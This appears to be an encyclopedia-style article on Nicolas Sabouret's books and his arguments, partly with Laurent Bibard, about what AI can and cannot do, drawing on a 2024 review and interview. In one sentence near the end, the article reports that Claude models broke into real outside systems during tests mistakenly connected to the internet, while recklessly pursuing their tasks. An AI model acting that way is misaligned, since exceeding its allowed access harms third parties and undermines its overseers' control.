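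Whether any machine reproduces human thought is still disputed. But the book's view of general AI has dated badly since 2020, because single models now write prose and computer code, translate and solve mathematical problems. Sabouret himself writes in the second edition that ChatGPT can talk about any subject in any language.

Sabouret addresses the dangers of AI in chapter 16, subtitled "Understanding That AI Can Be Misused". He takes the same position in the introduction to the second edition, where he writes that AI has no secret plan to enslave humanity and that people must learn to control it and guard against misuse, as with any tool. This is a reasonable answer to science fiction but a less complete account of risk, because a program can also do harm when nobody misuses it. As he explains in the first chapter, a machine carries out its instructions even when they are not what the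 programmer meant. He is more cheerful in the final chapter, where he promises that AI "has good days ahead".

### The Renault 4 and Carl Lewis

In 2021, Sabouret told Université Paris-Saclay that people are sometimes surprised when a machine beats a human at Go, but nobody is surprised that a Renault 4, a small and basic French car, can beat the Olympic sprinter Carl Lewis over 100 metres. He added that he likes to remind people that "machines work thanks to humans and for humans". In the second edition of the book, the sprinter is Usain Bolt.

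The comparison shows that a machine can outperform people without doing the task the way they do, as a car can beat a runner without running. Likewise, a win at Go is not evidence that a program thinks like a Go player, let alone that it has a mind or wants to win.

Sabouret's comparison with a car does not show that AlphaGo lacks intelligence. Running is defined by how the body moves, so everyone agrees that driving is not running, but people do not agree on how to define intelligence. Someone who defines it as the ability to solve difficult problems could accept everything Sabouret says about the car and still call AlphaGo intelligent, at least within Go.

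The comparison also makes the surprise at AlphaGo seem sillier than it was. People had known for generations that cars were faster than runners, whereas many Go experts expected that computers would not beat the best players for years. Programmers can also apply the learning methods behind a Go program to other problems, while a car's speed does not help it do anything else. In the book, Sabouret asks whether anyone expects a racing car to beat eggs and do the laundry. Nobody does, but researchers have to test how far one learning program can extend to new tasks.

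## Public arguments about what AI is and cannot do (2022 to 2026)

After his first popular book, Sabouret began to write more directly about the limits of AI. In a ten-page chapter, *What Artificial Intelligence Can Do and What It Cannot Do* (2022), he argues that AI is not the solution to everything and that AI programs share the limits of all computation. Overcoming these limits takes a lot of human expertise, so he concludes that AI systems consist largely of human intelligence. The chapter is part of a collection about how AI and online platforms will affect people's skills, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online.

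He had made a similar argument in his first popular book, where he credits any intelligence in an AI program to the programmer. This view fits older chess programs well, because people wrote their rules for evaluating a position. But in 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, given only the rules of chess. It then beat one of the strongest conventional programs. Sabouret's conclusion therefore fits some AI systems much better than others.

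### A computer scientist and a philosopher

Sabouret made his case at greater length in *L'intelligence artificielle n'est pas une question technologique* ("Artificial intelligence is not a technological question"), which he wrote with the philosopher Laurent Bibard. Éditions de l'Aube published it in April 2023. In November 2024, Bruno Mermet, a computer scientist at Université Le Havre-Normandie, reviewed the book in *1024*, the bulletin of the French computing society. The article included an interview with Sabouret and Bibard, who chose to answer jointly.

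The two men met at a popular science event at ESSEC, a French business school, where Sabouret had been invited because of his 2019 book. Bibard, who teaches there and works on leadership, ethics and complexity, gave a talk on what characterises human beings and what people project onto machines. Sabouret told Mermet that Bibard explained in simple terms some ideas that Sabouret had struggled to put into words when answering people who confused human and artificial intelligence. They began meeting for coffee every month or two, and Bibard eventually asked why they weren't recording their conversations. They had planned to write their joint book as a dialogue, but the publisher advised against it.

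According to the summary of the paperback edition, Bibard and Sabouret (2024) start from the view that the problem lies in what people expect from their own creations, not in artificial intelligence itself. When ESSEC Metalab (2023), a centre at the business school, announced a public discussion of the book, it described Sabouret as the computer scientist who knows what the machine does and does not do, and Bibard as the philosopher who takes a deliberately "naive" position and asks whether the machine's uses make sense.

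According to Mermet, the book begins with the reasons many people dislike computer tools. One is that companies, purely to cut costs, replace human advisers with programs that can handle only standard cases. A customer with an unusual problem then has nobody to turn to. The authors don't regard AI as a special case for employment, since people have always made tools to ease or remove tedious work. They also use Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners mistake shadows on a wall for reality, to discuss why it is so hard to free someone from a false belief.

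Sabouret and his co-author Bibard disagreed about the term "artificial intelligence". Bibard did not want to use it. Sabouret thinks he persuaded him by explaining its history, though he agrees that people now often use it for digital technology in general. Bibard still tells audiences that, in the strong sense, there is no artificial intelligence, only calculation. Sabouret similarly says in his own talks that there is no intelligence in artificial intelligence, no learning in machine learning and no neurons in neural networks.

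The part about neurons is true. An artificial neuron is a small calculation that multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. It has little in common with a living cell. The part about learning is harder to defend. Computer scientists usually say that a program learns if its performance on a task improves with experience, and many programs meet that definition, including those that Sabouret taught when to ask each other questions. He presumably means that programs don't learn as people do, which is a weaker claim.

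Mermet thought the book would teach an open-minded computer scientist little, but he recommended it for helping specialists explain AI to others and for making readers question their certainties. He describes Sabouret as a colleague from the same scientific community, so he was not an entirely detached reviewer. But his interview questions were fairly demanding, particularly one about whether a computer could reproduce a brain.

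### Could a computer reproduce human intelligence?

Bibard and Sabouret maintain in the book that no machine can reproduce human intelligence. Mermet asked them to find the flaw in the following argument:

1. Human intelligence comes from the functioning of the brain.
2. The brain is a set of connected neurons that work by electrochemical processes.
3. A computer can reproduce any electrochemical process.
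4. Therefore, a computer can reproduce human intelligence.

Sabouret objected to the first and third steps. He said that intelligence is not limited to reasoning in the brain, because emotions and the whole body contribute to it, but he accepted the first step if "brain" meant the centre of the nervous system, where all emotions arrive. His main objection, to the third step, was that every operation in a simulation takes computing time, and reproducing all the brain's processes would take an astronomical amount of it.

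Bibard saw the main flaw in the first step. He recalled a continuing education student who began a sentence with "My brain...". He jokingly interrupted her to say that he would run away if he found thirty brains on the tables in front of him. He teaches people, and nobody has seen a human brain work outside a body. He added that humans have neurons even in the stomach, and that Taoists consider eating and thinking the same process.

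The objection about the body makes the task larger but does not show that it is impossible. If the stomach and the hormones also work by physical and chemical processes, Mermet could replace "brain" with "body" throughout and make the same argument. Bibard would still need to explain why a computer could not simulate the body too. One possible explanation is the American philosopher John Searle's well-known argument that a simulated mind need not think, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Neither author used this argument in the interview.

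The strength of Sabouret's objection about time depends on how detailed the simulation has to be. The brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons. Updating each one a thousand times per simulated second, with ten operations per update, would take roughly 10<sup>18</sup> operations, about as many as the fastest supercomputers can perform in one real second.

Simulating every molecule in the brain would take far more computation. The brain contains more than 10<sup>25</sup> molecules, and chemists typically simulate molecules in steps of about 10<sup>-15</sup> seconds. Even with one operation per molecule at each step, simulating one second would require 10<sup>40</sup> operations. The same supercomputer would need about 300 trillion years, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe.

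Sabouret is clearly right if intelligence depends on the behaviour of individual molecules. If the activity of synapses is enough, the number of operations is no longer the obstacle, although researchers would still have to measure the connections and find out how each one behaves. Nobody yet knows which level of detail is sufficient. His objection concerns what is feasible, so it does not rule out a machine that had enough time.

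It also applies only to machines that copy the brain's processes, and a machine may reach the same results in another way, as Sabouret's own example of chess shows. Bibard told Mermet that he loved the clarity of Sabouret's remark that there are more possible games of chess than atoms in the visible universe. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10<sup>120</sup> games, while the usual estimate for atoms is about 10<sup>80</sup>. Chess programs therefore approximate, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

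Sabouret uses the example to explain that AI is imperfect, since an approximation can be wrong. But the example also shows that a machine can do a task better than any person even when the exact calculation would be impossibly long. His research on emotion worked in a similar way. Observers recognised the behaviour of COR-E's agents as angry, although the program did not simulate brain chemistry.

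Mermet reports that the authors also base their claims about AI's limits on undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. The classic example is determining whether any given program will eventually stop. This limit is mathematically proven, so better computers won't remove it. However, it separates machines from humans only if humans can solve the problem in every case, and there is no evidence that they can.

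### ChatGPT and the past

Mermet also asked ChatGPT to summarize the book, giving it the title and the authors' names, posts and fields, but none of the text. In Mermet's condensed version, the reply listed four subjects: the definition of intelligence, the impact on work and the economy, ethics and responsibility, and the governance of AI.

Sabouret said that the summary did not match the plan of the book at all. He and Bibard had not defined intelligence, had touched on work only marginally, and had said very little about governance. They had written about the ethics and responsibility of humans, not of machines. He took the result as further proof that humans can step outside a framework while machines remain shut in the past. He borrowed the term "de-coincidence" from the French philosopher François Jullien, who uses it for breaking away from a settled way of thinking. In these terms,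 a machine "coincides" with its past. Bibard objected instead that the summary as a whole made no sense, though he allowed that a few of the words might seem relevant, perhaps for statistical reasons.

The test cannot support Sabouret's conclusion, because a person who had not read the book would also have had to guess, and would probably have guessed something similar. To compare humans with machines, Mermet would have had to give the same few facts to people who had not read the book, or give ChatGPT the text. The guess was also not especially bad. In his review, Mermet mentions a passage on the notion of intelligence, the effect of AI on jobs, and the reasons why an AI cannot be responsible for anything. ChatGPT guessed several of these subjects but missed the authors' approach to them, which it could not have learned from the title alone.

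According to Mermet, Sabouret argues in the book that AI does not create. This general claim is more interesting than the test. A language model learns from existing texts, so it is reasonable to ask whether it can produce anything that goes beyond those texts. Mathematics is a good place to check, because a proof of an open problem cannot be a copy of an earlier one, and other people can verify it.

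In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. For example, nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing form twelve such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points, however they are arranged. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, The Decoder, May 2026). In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture in algebra, which someone had found using the AI model Fable. Tao considered it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it.

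Both results came well after the interview, but they show that AI can now produce correct mathematics that no earlier text contained. Sabouret could reply that people chose the problems and that a machine steps outside the framework only when it produces a new question of its own. That would be narrower than his 2024 claim. It would also set a high standard for humans, since most mathematicians spend much of their time on problems that other people posed.

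### Responsibility and the human safeguard

When Sabouret corrected ChatGPT's summary, he insisted that responsibility belongs to humans, not machines. Mermet reports that the book explains why it makes no sense to call an AI responsible, and why removing every human from a system that makes decisions is a problem. A person can solve a new problem and stop a stupid or dangerous decision.

To illustrate this second role, the authors describe a controversy between Charles Perrow and Karl Weick, two American scholars of organisations. Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) names two features that together make a major accident almost inevitable, whatever safety measures people add. One is complexity, meaning that parts of the system can affect one another in unforeseen ways. The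 other is tight coupling, meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system works, not because they happen often.

Weick belongs to a group of researchers who asked why some organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents. They called these "high reliability organisations", and aircraft carriers are a standard example. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists some of their practices, including constant vigilance and training, learning from near misses, and simulating failures. Weick emphasises the attention that staff pay to small signs of trouble. These organisations also let the person who knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever that person's rank. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong on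 the deck can stop a landing.

Weick's side of the controversy supports Bibard and Sabouret, but Perrow's poses a problem for them. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators believed the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. People were in charge throughout, and they made the accident worse because they did not understand what was happening. A person can act as a safeguard only with enough time, the right information and the authority to stop the machine. An employee given two seconds to approve each of a program's recommendations has none of these.

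Other researchers doubt that the controversy can be settled in the terms the two sides used. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that the two sides did not address each other's arguments and confused reliability with safety. A reliable program does what its designers specified, but it can still cause an accident if they specified the wrong thing. Bourrier (2011) points out that both theories apply to only a small number of cases, and that the original high reliability organisations worked under a strict requirement never to fail. Neither theory was meant for systems like an automated customer service desk, so the controversy is more useful as an illustration of the authors' argument than as evidence for it.

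Sabouret said the most interesting thing he learned from Bibard was that some catastrophes are inevitable, but human fallibility allows people to recover from them. Bibard's answer to a question about animals helps explain this apparent paradox. He described animals as almost prefabricated for a particular environment, so they disappear if someone destroys it, while humans are fragile and poorly adapted to begin with, so they have to be adaptable. Sabouret sees this combination of weakness and adaptability as crucial to the difference between humans and AI. The idea is suggestive, but rats and crows also cope well with new environments, and a species can be fragile without being adaptable.

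A program cannot be responsible in the legal or moral sense, since a court cannot usefully punish it or make it pay compensation, but it is often hard to decide which human is responsible. If a company installs a cheap program that cannot deal with unusual cases, the company is clearly to blame when the program fails customers with such cases. Blame is harder to assign when a program does something that its developer, owner and user all failed to foresee, because a judge who accepts that humans are responsible must still decide how to divide responsibility among the three.

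Bibard went further than Sabouret in rejecting both enthusiasm for technology and fear of it as absurd. He said that technologies by themselves solve nothing and threaten nothing, because everything depends on what people dream of and do with them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described how its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests that people had mistakenly connected to the internet, and blamed the models' reckless pursuit of their tasks as well as the human error. Bibard can still hold people responsible for such incidents, but nobody had set out to misuse the models.

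Both authors want the public to understand AI better, because people who do not know how these tools work may use them in risky ways. Mermet says they call for education at every level, above all in politics but also throughout school. This follows from their view of responsibility, since voters and managers can hardly answer for systems they do not understand. However, education alone would not give more time to the employee who has two seconds per decision.

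### The 2025 edition

ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney both became available to the public in 2022. Mermet complains that television programmes have since tended to treat generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, as if it were all of AI. Sabouret's 2019 book predates both programs. The second edition, published on 18 November 2025, has a longer title, *Comprendre l'intelligence artificielle et les IA génératives* ("Understanding artificial intelligence and generative AIs"), and 240 pages instead of 196.

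The new title suggests that much of the added material is about generative AI. The publisher still describes the book as a general introduction to AI, covering the main techniques, the difficulties that researchers, engineers and users face, and the place of AI in society.

Apart from the book, Sabouret does not appear to have made any public statement in 2025 or 2026 about generative AI, the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it, so it is not known whether the mathematical results or the security incidents of 2026 have changed his mind. Bibard returned to the subject in 2025 with a chapter called "L'intelligence artificielle, une question politique" ("Artificial intelligence, a political question"), which ESSEC's *Book chapters* lists under his name alone.
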